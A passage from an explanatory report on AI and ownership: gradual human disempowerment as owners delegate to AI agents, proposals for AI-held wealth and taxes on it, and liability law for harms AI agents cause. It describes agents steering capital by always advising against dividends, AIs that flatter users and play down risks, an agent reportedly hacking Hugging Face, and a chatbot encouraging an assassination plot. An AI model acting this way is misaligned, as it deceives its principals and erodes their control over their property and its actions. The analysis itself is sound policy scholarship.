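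Human owners can grow richer even as their share falls. If human-owned capital grew by 5 per cent a year, it would be about twelve times larger after 50 years, even in the worst row of the table. Millidge accepts this. He thinks many descendants of aristocrats are better off than they would have been without industry, since a minor rich person today has medicine and comforts that a powerful lord lacked. He expects something similar for people who own capital when the AI economy takes off. But he thinks they will lose the ability to decide where the economy goes, over a transition that takes many decades or even centuries.

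### Whether AI systems could have wealth of their own

The calculations assume that AI systems can hold wealth, or at least steer it to their own ends. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, challenges that assumption. If AIs earn no wages and own no property, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition might force an owner to let her AI make money without supervision, but it gives her no reason to let the AI keep the money.

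Some people, including Guive Assadi, want AIs to own property for other reasons. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving an AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing power it needs to exist. The hope, much like Assadi's, is that AIs with secure rights would keep the peace and help police any that didn't. Lawmakers who accepted that reasoning would create the separate pool of AI wealth that Millidge's argument depends on.

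Wealth could also reach AI systems through arrangements that seem harmless. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) describes a hypothetical man, Brad, who wants his AI companion, Amer, to care for Christopher after Brad dies. Brad leaves money for Christopher's care without making Amer a beneficiary, but part of the money keeps Amer running. Current law probably permits this. Brad might also ask Amer to manage his intellectual property or a charity he founded, which would require Amer to make its own economic judgements. According to the paper, the line between managing someone's property and owning property "can dissolve quickly in practice", and thousands of companions like Amer could become a new kind of economic actor.

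A company could drift the same way without any change of title. The agents that run the woman's business might recommend every year that it spend its profits on more computing power instead of paying her a dividend. Because the business is growing, each recommendation is plausible, and the director accepts it. She owns everything the company buys, but receives nothing from it and has no part in choosing it. She has lost very little if she can order a dividend and get one, but if the agents can always produce a convincing reason to wait, the capital is used roughly as it would be if they owned it.

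Economists have begun to model ownership by AI systems. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe a "dual" economy in which AI systems respect human property but accumulate physical capital of their own. If *K* is all physical capital, *r* the yearly return on it and ζ the fraction that AI systems own, then humans receive (1 − ζ)*rK* from capital before tax. Suppose total capital grows tenfold while the AI fraction rises from 1 to 90 per cent, and the return stays the same. Humans then go from owning 99 units out of 100 to 100 out of 1,000, so their income from capital barely changes while the economy becomes ten times as large. In this model, it makes no difference to a country's people whether AIs or foreigners receive the rest.

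Growiec and colleagues expect ζ to approach 1, so that the human part of the economy gradually becomes negligible. Their model deliberately leaves preferences open, so it doesn't derive this from how humans and AIs save. The expectation seems to come from their picture of the human economy, which combines human-owned capital with human thinking, helped at most by AI tools. Such an economy would fall behind, but an owner who let advanced AI run her capital while keeping the income would not be part of it. Their argument doesn't show why she would become poorer relative to the AIs.

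### Why competition favours delegation

Kulveit and colleagues give a reason owners might lose control even if AI systems never pursue goals of their own. They point out that the economy serves people partly because people do the work and buy the products. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of American GDP, and pay for labour has been around 60 per cent for over a century. Coffee is easy to buy because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it and customers have earned the money to pay for it. Workers can also strike or refuse to join an industry they dislike, and consumers can boycott it. Nobody designed most of this as a means of control, and Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate it because they have never seen an economy without it.

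AI weakens this influence when it replaces human labour. Harmful businesses can use competent AI systems that never object, unions have less labour to withhold, and households without wages have less to spend. AI systems would also take over decisions about investments, hiring and suppliers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, no earlier technology did this, because machines took over narrow tasks and left the more complicated ones to people.

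Competition speeds up the process. Suppose the director of the woman's company reviews price changes every evening, while a rival lets its agents change prices every minute without asking anyone. The rival wins customers whenever the price of timber moves. To avoid losing money, the director drops his review, first for timber and then for everything. A year later, he stops reviewing the choice of suppliers for the same reason. The company now has no point at which a human decides, although nobody has deceived the woman and she might have approved each step if asked.

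Other pressures also favor AI over human workers. Copying an AI system is much cheaper than training a new employee, so investors prefer companies that rely on AI. Employers must pay social contributions for people and follow rules about their wages and safety, but face few comparable rules for software. Once people expect AI to take over a job, they stop learning it, and after some years nobody is left who could take it back. This loss of skill would matter to an owner who delegated assuming she could always hire humans again.

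Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps much richer than now, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. Measured growth is high, but more and more economic activity goes into building computers for purposes unrelated to people. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because supplying food and housing is no longer profitable. The richest people would presumably reach that point last. Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent either outcome.

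### Whether owners would notice and correct the drift

Critics doubt this last claim. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed David Duvenaud about his paper with Kulveit and others, asked how people could become economically disempowered if they owned all the AIs and therefore received everything the AIs earned. Duvenaud holds that competition leads to a race to the bottom even among people whose personal AIs are perfectly aligned with them. But as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out, an aligned AI can also advise its owner. If she were about to lose control of her company by delegating, a truthful adviser would warn her, and she would have strong reason to listen.

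According to the notes, handing decisions to AI is often an improvement. A person who lets a loyal and more competent adviser run her affairs may get more of what she wants than by running them herself. She would still have effective control if the adviser answered her questions honestly and followed her instructions. Similarly, the director who dropped his evening review has lost nothing important if he can restore it.

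The critics also expect coordination to be fairly easy, because a few countries and companies lead in AI and the people who run them would see the same warnings. The process would be slow enough for them to study it and respond, with help from AI. For these reasons *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats the concentration of power among a small number of people as a much greater danger than the disempowerment of everyone. The notes contain a guess that, if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Most people own little capital, so the critics' optimism about owners does not apply to them.

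Supporters of the disempowerment view doubt that good advice would be enough to keep owners in control. Political leaders can already get honest and competent advisers, yet they regularly appoint bad ones. An owner might also understand the warning and still delegate, because the benefits come long before the harms. She could accept a century of great wealth after which nobody controls the AI. If her rivals accept such a deal, she may have to do the same to stay in business, even though she cares about what comes later. Owners who wanted to stop together would have to agree on how to share the burden, and no division is obviously right.

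The critics' own notes include a story in which things go wrong. About twenty companies build advanced AI and hundreds more adapt it for customers. People increasingly buy systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. Some customers still pay for truthful AI, but others take its warnings as an insult and dispute that it is more truthful. The careful minority deploys less AI and starts fewer companies, so its share of the economy shrinks. None of the AIs seeks power, but they aren't fully aligned, because they don't tell people what they need to know.

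It also matters whom an AI is aligned with. Most agents will work for companies and governments, and an agent loyal to a company may not be loyal to its shareholders. An owner's agents might act in her name but serve the organisation, just as Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name although kings long ago lost any say in how it is spent. The comparison is imperfect because Parliament beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, and later kings gave way with those examples in mind, whereas owners might lose control through quiet administrative drift.

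### Taxing what AI systems earn

If AI systems acquire incomes, governments could tax them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests a rate above 50 per cent, with the proceeds going to humans. Even a 50 per cent rate would make a great difference. Suppose AI-run capital earns 15 per cent a year and human capital earns 5 per cent. If humans receive half of the AI systems' returns and invest it, the human share of capital falls from 99 per cent but levels off at 75 per cent. At that point, AI-run capital grows by 7.5 per cent a year after tax, and human capital grows at the same rate, with 5 per cent coming from its own returns and 2.5 per cent from the transfer.

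The tax has to be collected for as long as the gap in returns lasts, from taxpayers who might disguise consumption as investment or split themselves among many companies. Kulveit and colleagues add that such a remedy makes people depend on the state just when the state depends less on them. Governments funded by oil can neglect their citizens because they don't need them as taxpayers, and a government funded by taxes from AI might do the same. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes the A-corp, is more confident about politics. It notes that the returns from automation must go somewhere, and that humans will still be able to vote and to regulate AI.

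Owners of capital would be in a better position than wage earners because they would not need the transfer to live. But they would need the state to enforce their claims, which is a more basic need. They need this today as well, but someone who loses her savings today can usually go back to work.

### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Millidge's historical comparison is partly right. Thomas Piketty estimates that farmland made up more than half of Britain's national wealth around 1700 and a few per cent at most by the early twenty-first century. A family that had kept all its money in farmland would have seen its share of the country's wealth collapse. But landowning families did not have to decline with farmland, because they could sell fields and buy railway shares. Some also had coal under their land or a city growing on it.

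Evidence about families is less favourable to him. The economic historians Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins used rare surnames to trace English families' wealth at death between 1858 and 2012. They estimated that 70 to 75 per cent of a family's relative advantage in wealth passes to each generation, much more than studies of parents and children alone usually find. At 70 per cent, measured on a logarithmic scale, a family ten times as rich as the average would have children about five times as rich, grandchildren three times and great-grandchildren a little over twice. Wealth on this scale can outlast the industry that produced it, although it eventually disappears.

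These findings don't settle the question either. Clark and Cummins studied rich families in general, many of whom made their money in trade or industry, so the results don't show what happened to aristocrats in particular. Counting the titled families who are rich today would be worse, because it leaves out those who declined. Nobles were around 2 per cent of Europe's population in the eighteenth century, and most of their descendants no longer live on rents from land. The most important limitation is that Clark and Cummins measured only how families fared relative to other humans, and a family can hold that position while humans as a group lose ground to AI systems.

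Inherited wealth also does not show that the heirs directed anything. A duke's great-grandson may live very well on a portfolio that a bank manages for him and have no influence over the factories in it. This fits quite closely with Millidge's prediction that owners will become comfortable and unimportant. It also fits the critics' prediction that owners will keep receiving the income.

Owners with AI differ from the landed aristocracy mainly in the help available to them. A landowner in 1800 who wanted to move into cotton had to find an able manufacturer, and any manufacturer good enough to make him rich had ambitions of his own. If the aristocracy had owned most of the capital and commanded the loyalty of most industrialists, it would probably have kept its position. Owners with aligned AI would have roughly that advantage. The comparison with the aristocracy is therefore a good guide if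 AI systems turn out to be unreliable, but not otherwise.

### Proving what one owns

Owners might also lose control because they can't find out what they own. An ordinary investor relies on capital tending to gain value, on knowing enough to buy sensibly, and on being able to defend her stake. Advanced AI may well increase the returns on capital, and buying sensibly takes little more than buying a broad fund and holding it. But defending her stake depends on reliable information, and AI makes convincing forgeries easy to produce. For a long time photographs, voices and films were hard to fake, which is why banks accepted recorded voices as proof of identity and courts accepted film as evidence.

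In an extreme case, someone takes over an investor's internet connection and fakes what she sees online. Her broker's website shows that her shares in the chipmaker Nvidia are worthless, news sites carry stories about why, and commentators she trusts appear to discuss the collapse. If she calls the police, she can't be sure who answers. The fraud would be hard to keep up, since a colleague with a different connection would see different news.

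Quieter losses seem more likely. The managers of a company could pay large salaries to favoured investors instead of dividends, or sell the company cheaply to a buyer in which the largest shareholders have a stake. The law protects small shareholders against much of this, but only if someone notices and sues. If the paperwork becomes too complicated for outsiders to follow, owners could lose their property to a few other owners through procedures that look entirely legal.

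No larger shareholder can cheat the woman with the holding company, but she still depends on the agents for the company's figures. If one agent records the sales, another prepares the accounts and a third checks them for the auditor, she may be unable to tell whether the profit she owns was $1,000,000 last year or $1,400,000.

But people managed property for centuries when anyone could forge a letter. They relied on witnesses, public registers and firms that would be ruined if they lied. Easy forgery would make such institutions more valuable, which would give someone a reason to provide them. The worry is therefore strongest for a period when fakes have improved faster than the checks against them, or for a country where the institutions stop working.

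### What would count for or against this view

Both sides expect companies to hand more work to AI, so the share they hand over will not settle whether owners keep control. Kulveit and colleagues propose to measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and the amount those systems spend without supervision. These figures would measure how much companies had delegated, but not whether owners could reverse it or were content with the results.

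It would be more informative to compare the returns of companies that keep humans in charge of important decisions with the returns of those that don't. If they were nearly equal, competition would not force owners to give up control. A persistent gap of several percentage points would support Kulveit and colleagues, particularly if the companies that kept humans in charge shrank or abandoned the practice. The example of the director and his evening review assumes such a gap, but the gap may be small in businesses where customers care more about reliability than about the latest price.

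Millidge's first four mechanisms would threaten humans as a group much more if legislatures or courts let AI systems keep what they earn, or if trusts like Brad's became common and nobody enforced their terms. Millidge thinks there is little commercial reason to build AIs that act independently of any human, because most buyers want systems that do as they are told. He would also like to ban populations of AIs that support themselves. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits on AI ownership too, but regard them as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get round a rule the more profit it costs them. If a country kept such limits for a decade without falling behind its neighbours, that would be good evidence against the view that they are only stopgaps.

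For a single owner, the evidence could be quite simple. An owner who never disagrees with her agents doesn't find out whether she could overrule them, so the woman might order her company to do something its agents advise against, such as paying out half its profits or buying timber only from suppliers she has visited. She would have some evidence of control if the order took effect, an outsider could confirm that it had, and the company was still in business two years later.

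## The view that human principals must answer for what their AI systems do

The builder whose scaffold gave way wants compensation whether or not the woman still controls her company. Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, would have the court look past the purchasing agent to the people who built it, rented it out and put it to work. In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017), he warned against imagining a little person inside a program, with its own intentions. He proposed three laws for the people who use robots, in place of the three that the novelist Isaac Asimov wrote for robots to obey. Under Balkin's laws, these people owe care and loyalty to their customers, have duties to the wider public, and must not push the costs of their systems onto others.

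Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, turned this into a proposal about liability. Many laws depend on what a person intended, and present AI systems have no intentions in the human sense. A company that replaced an employee with software might therefore escape a rule that would have applied to the employee. But courts have long judged people whose thoughts they can't read, and companies, which have no single mind. Sometimes they ascribe an intention, so that someone who knows his act is practically certain to cause an injury is treated as having intended it. In other cases they ignore intentions and compare a person's conduct with that of a reasonable person.

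Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that an AI system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule depends on whether a human acted knowingly or recklessly, courts would instead consider whether the people who designed, maintained and used the system behaved reasonably. Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's states of mind mainly to protect their liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the US Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats understood that he was frightening people, since speakers might otherwise censor themselves. That reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and won't censor itself out of fear.

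They find three grounds on which someone could owe the builder money. First, a principal answers for what an agent does on its behalf, and using software instead of a person should not reduce anyone's duty of care. Second, people who design, train or supervise an agent carelessly answer for their carelessness. Third, a firm that hosts a program for others must make it reasonably safe if a reasonable person would know that it may cause harm. In the clamp case, the woman's company is the principal and supervisor, and the provider is the designer and host.

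The ground of liability a court picks can change the outcome. If the company answers for the agent's acts, the court compares the purchase with what a careful human buyer would have done. A careful buyer would have asked for safety certificates, so the company pays even if its director took every sensible precaution. If the company answers only for careless supervision, the court examines the director's conduct, and the claim fails if he tested the agent for months and had no reason to expect trouble.

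Ayres and Balkin don't quite settle the choice. Their principle about replacing people with software favours the comparison with a human buyer. But for a chatbot that accuses a real person of invented crimes, they ask whether its designers were negligent, as a court would ask about a badly designed product, and refuse to compare the chatbot with a careless journalist. Kaminski notes in *The Developing Law of AI* that early debates about AI and law, for which she cites Balkin, were mostly about what should happen when a machine replaces a driver, doctor or judge. She warns that the alternative, regulating AI by its risks, has problems of its own.

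### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described what he called a responsibility gap. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), Matthias argued that manufacturers have traditionally answered for defects in their products. But a machine that learns may act in ways its manufacturer can neither foresee nor control, so it is hard to hold the manufacturer responsible. Society must then ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do. Krook extends the argument to users, who write an agent's instructions but can't predict how it will carry them out. The agent may make a mistake, or an outsider may secretly give it other instructions.

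This argument is much stronger for blame than for compensation. Under vicarious liability, a delivery firm already pays when its driver runs someone over. A legislature can close the gap in compensation similarly, by making deployers or providers pay even when they are not at fault. The gap is harder to close for prison sentences, because most people think it unjust to punish someone for an act he neither chose nor could have foreseen. But using a machine whose behavior one can't predict is itself a choice, and Ayres and Balkin want the law to cover the decision whether to use AI.

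The economist Shruti Rajagopalan gives a historical reason to look for a responsible human. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she argues that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to modern corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have existed for two thousand years and have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents, by contrast, act without any legal status and sometimes without an identifiable human behind them. Making them legal persons would not supply the missing officeholder, and Rajagopalan considers it neither necessary nor sufficient.

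Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also think the law can work without granting AI personhood. They separate whether an AI system has rights from who answers for its conduct. A court could treat the conduct as intentional for one purpose, such as a claim for damages. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the court could then assign that conduct to a developer, a deployer, a user or a firm that built the system into a larger product.

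### Attribution step by step

The oldest rules for treating one actor's deeds as another's come from the law of agency. American courts often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of that law. In a guide on Mondaq, a law firm expects courts to apply several of the *Restatement*'s doctrines to AI agents. Suppose the supplier of the clamps demands payment, and the company refuses because it can't lawfully sell them.

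The company owes the money if its agent had actual authority, meaning the company had told it, in words or by conduct, that it could place such an order. Settings and permissions can serve as words, and months of letting similar orders through can serve as conduct. The director's instruction neither allowed nor forbade uncertified clamps. Under the Restatement, a human buyer's authority would depend on what he reasonably believed the director wanted. An experienced buyer could hardly have believed that the director wanted scaffolding parts that might kill someone. An AI agent may have no beliefs, but a court could ask what a reasonable person in its place would have understood. The court would then probably find no actual authority.

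The supplier could still win by showing apparent authority, which means that something the company did led him to reasonably believe the agent could place the order. The company gave the agent a purchasing account in the company's name and paid earlier bills, which would normally be enough. This doctrine suits AI agents well because it doesn't depend on anything that happened inside the agent. But if the supplier knew that nobody could lawfully sell the clamps, he would have trouble claiming that he thought the company wanted them.

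Even an unauthorised order binds the company if the company ratifies it, which means knowingly accepting the benefit afterwards. The company put the clamps on its shelves and sold some to the builder. But ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts, and nobody at the company knew that the certificates were missing. This defence is weaker because the clerk approved 900 orders at once. Under the Restatement, someone who knows that he is ignorant of the details and approves anyway may take on the risk. A company that routinely approves orders without reading them may therefore have ratified purchases it knew nothing about.

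A more basic difficulty is that the Restatement defines agency as a relationship to which both sides agree, and software can't legally consent to anything. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, like a telephone. For contracts, this is worse for the company, because a principal can argue that an employee exceeded his authority but can't argue that about an instrument. Nearly every American state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which electronic agents can make a contract that no human has read.

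However, classifying an AI agent as an instrument can disadvantage the person it injures. An employer is vicariously liable only if an employee committed a wrong. If an instrument can't commit a wrong, the victim must find a person who was at fault, and may face Matthias's responsibility gap. Comparing the agent with a careful human buyer would avoid this problem, but courts would have to accept the comparison as an extension of existing law.

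The builder may not need any of this, because many American states hold commercial sellers strictly liable for defective goods. The company sold him the clamps, so it doesn't matter who or what originally bought them. Attribution matters more when the company has sold nothing defective. If its pricing agents had settled on high prices with a rival's agents, for instance, a court would have to decide whether the two companies had made an agreement.

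### What courts have decided

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on the airline's website told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page that ruled out refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

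Lawyers often cite the case to show that companies can't disclaim responsibility for their AI, and Dickinson Wright expects American courts to agree. But it is a weak precedent, since the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. The tribunal also found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, so it didn't have to decide whether an airline that had taken such care would still have had to pay.

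In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued a provider of applicant-screening software for discrimination by race, age and disability. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and that all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let the main claims go ahead. She reasoned that Workday could count as the employers' agent under the discrimination statutes because they had given it the task of rejecting applicants, which they used to do themselves.

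The agent in *Mobley* is Workday, a company that can consent to act for others, so the ruling doesn't treat software as an agent and the Restatement's difficulty doesn't arise. The case is important because it shows that a provider may be liable alongside, or instead of, the customer who used its system. The theory may not extend to buying clamps, because discrimination statutes expressly mention employers' agents. The 2024 ruling established only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could support a claim. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. In November 2026 Dickinson Wright still cited the case only for letting a job applicant proceed.

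In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered whose knowledge counts when programs contract with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with automatic software. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut off its trading program from outside prices, and the exchange ran short of offers. When offers were short, B2C2's software used a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine's system closed out two other customers' positions at that price, and B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

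Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 must have known they were a mistake, but only programs had taken part in the trades. A four-to-one majority of the court therefore looked at what B2C2's programmer had known or suspected from when he wrote the software until the programs made the contracts. He had not expected the fallback price to catch people trading by mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for reversing them. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of such prices, and would have let Quoine undo the trades.

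The majority's test worked because the programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the programmer had in effect made the decisions in advance. Nobody made the decision about the clamps in advance, since the people who trained the model had never heard of the wholesaler and the director had written only a short instruction. Under the majority's test, a court might find that nobody had the relevant knowledge, which would benefit a company whose agent had exploited someone else's mistake. Mance's test would still give an answer, for much the same reason as Ayres and Balkin's.

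### What the statutes change

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system caused the alleged harm autonomously. This applies to both the woman's company and the provider, but it doesn't make either of them liable. The Indian Express reports that a defendant can still argue that its conduct did not lead to the injury or that others share responsibility. The statute also allows evidence about whether the harm was foreseeable, so the director can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. That is very close to the barred argument that the agent did it on its own, and courts will have to decide how much the statute limits what defendants can argue.

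The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm. Its new Product Liability Directive, like its 1985 predecessor, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A court deciding whether a system was defective must consider any ability the system had to keep learning after its release. A firm that substantially modifies a system outside the manufacturer's control takes on a manufacturer's liability. Courts can presume a defect when the defendant withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, or when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. The directive covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Until a country has done so, an injured person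 there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company.

The directive still leaves a good deal out. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. A rival firm that lost money because of the company's pricing agents would get nothing. Manufacturers can escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence. A company that only uses an AI agent is not its manufacturer, so it is not liable as one.

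The woman's company could still be liable for the clamps. If it were in Europe and the agent's cheap new supplier were outside the EU, the company would be an importer, and importers are strictly liable for defective goods they bring in. The agent would have created this liability by choosing that supplier, perhaps without any human noticing.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims based on fault, including claims against deployers. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone who wants to sue a careless deployer in Europe must still rely on national law, and usually has to prove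 both that the deployer was careless and that this caused the harm.

American proposals have also tended to focus on developers. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025 to classify AI systems as products and let individuals and attorneys general sue the companies that develop them. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*, deployers could also be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes a similar provision in a draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026. A company that rents agents and uses them as the provider intended would probably fall outside both provisions. Exempting such a company makes sense if the fault is in the model, since the provider can correct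 it for every customer at once, but it makes less sense for the clamps, because the director could have told the agents to require certificates.

### Criminal law

Criminal liability usually depends on what the defendant was thinking, unlike much civil liability. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. It also allows a victim who has lost at least $5,000 to sue. Suppose one of the company's pricing agents finds a rival's password online and uses it to read the rival's price list. An employee who did this on purpose would have committed a crime, but the director knew nothing about it and the agent has no guilty mind in the legal sense.

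After OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, several law firms considered how the Act would apply. According to the Indian Express, the firms thought no court had yet decided how to determine intent when an AI program rather than a human causes an intrusion. An appeals court ruled in August on Amazon's complaint about Perplexity's shopping agents, but those agents were acting for human users.

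Krook finds the same difficulty in British law, under which a person who intentionally encourages a crime can be as guilty as the one who commits it. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot companion that he meant to assassinate the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." Police later caught him in the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow. A human who encouraged him this way would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not decide whether the software was culpable or focus on its maker's liability. Krook would punish users who knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards, and would add strict liability for users where a risk is common knowledge and for developers where the harm is public or systemic.

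Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill on 1 October 2026 that would relax the requirement of intent. According to MeriTalk, their AI Agent Accountability Act would apply the hacking law to operators who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. This summary leaves unclear whether the operator or the agent must be reckless. Recklessness normally means ignoring a risk that one is aware of, which is an odd test to apply to software. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley describes the offence as deploying an agent recklessly. On his description, the director could be convicted only if he knew that the pricing agent might break into computers and used it anyway. If the agent's recklessness counted instead, knowingly running it might be enough to convict him.

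The bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and they failed to set up reasonable safeguards. "Had reason to know" is close to a negligence test, so a provider could be guilty even if nobody there intended or noticed the intrusion. After the summer of 2026, a leading provider could hardly claim it had no reason to suspect what its agents could do. The bill would also let federal and state attorneys general sue to stop offenders, and Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would face prison if they did not develop AI responsibly.

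This resembles Ayres and Balkin's proposal to replace knowledge and recklessness with a test of reasonable conduct. Their two worked examples are defamation and copyright, where defendants mostly risk having to pay money. Their argument that software has no liberty to protect is less convincing when the defendant is a human who may go to prison. Fines on companies would avoid this objection, but a rich provider might treat them as a cost of doing business.

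The bill had not become law by the middle of November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists it and Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act among the measures likely to occupy the next Congress. In October, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Trahan's draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so supporters would have to reintroduce both in January 2027. Democrats will then have majorities in both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but President Trump has repeatedly rejected more regulation of AI.

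*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) recommends another approach, which is to build agents that don't break the law. A pricing agent of this kind would refuse to use the rival's password. If providers could do this reliably, courts would have fewer cases to decide, but someone would still have to answer for the failures.

### The company, its director and its owner

In most of these cases the principal who must answer is a company, and its owners are much better protected. Suppose the builder wins $5 million and the company has only $2 million. The woman's shares become worthless, but because of limited liability she owes him nothing more. Courts rarely make exceptions. They may do so when, for example, an owner has drained the company of its money or used its bank account as her own, but using AI agents is not by itself a reason.

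Limited liability doesn't protect her from the consequences of her own actions. If she had told the purchasing agents to ignore safety certificates, the builder could sue her for negligence. Her holding company isn't liable for the wholesaler's debts just because it owns the wholesaler, but it may be liable for what it does itself. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) that a parent company that runs its subsidiary's factory can be directly liable for the factory's pollution. The holding company rents the agents that do the wholesaler's buying, so a court might find it was running that part of the business.

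Under these rules, a shareholder runs little legal risk if she never looks at what the AI agents buy, but she may be sued if she reads their orders and sends instructions. This was also true when all the employees were human, but then somebody in the business usually knew what it was buying. The law therefore gives owners a reason not to use their rights to keep AI agents under control, which should concern anyone who hopes they will.

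The director is more exposed, because he may be personally liable to the builder if his instruction was negligent, and he also owes the company a duty of oversight. The leading decision on that duty, Delaware's *Caremark* (1996), requires directors to try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to their attention. According to a later Delaware ruling, directors breach the duty if they set up no such system or consciously ignore the one they have.

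Claims of this kind seldom succeed, because a poor system is not enough to prove bad faith. In a rare exception, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell to proceed past the early stage. Three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream. Nothing mattered more to the business than food safety, yet the board had no committee for it and no regular way of hearing about it.

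A company that sells scaffolding depends on safe stock much as Blue Bell did. If its director receives daily reports on prices and shortages but has never arranged to hear whether goods are certified, his position is like that of Blue Bell's directors. If he set up an automatic check and it failed, he is probably not liable, because he tried. It is harder to say how a court would view a system in which the purchasing agents report on themselves.

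Governments may try to hold executives accountable more directly. Dickinson Wright reports that Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and, personally, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and suggests that other states may copy the approach.

The director owes the duty of oversight to the company, so any damages for poor oversight would go to the company, not directly to the builder. Ordinarily only a shareholder can sue on the company's behalf, and the woman, who is the only shareholder, might prefer simply to dismiss the director. But if the builder's $5 million judgment leaves the company insolvent, Delaware law lets its creditors, who now include the builder, bring the claim on its behalf. Even if he wins, he will share the proceeds with the other creditors, and the director may have little more than a house and some savings.

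## The view that AI-run entities must answer with their own assets

A director with a house and some savings can't compensate a crippled builder, and a court might not find that he was careless. Some legal scholars conclude that the law should also act on the AI system that bought the clamps. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue for this in detail in *How to Count AIs*. They want owners to answer for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but expect many harms to fall outside that rule.

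Arbel and colleagues ask what would happen if a Walmart employee went on a killing spree and the law could punish only Walmart. Sometimes the company would deserve it, because a manager encouraged the employee or failed to screen him. But often no manager could have known, whereas the employee knew his own plans and could easily have stopped himself. They think AI agents are in a similar position. Watching every act would cost an owner more than the agents saved her. No one fully controls an agent's goals either, because they come from a mixture of training data, rewards, the provider's instructions and the user's. Arbel and colleagues therefore think the law should threaten the agents themselves with a loss.

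### Which AI did it

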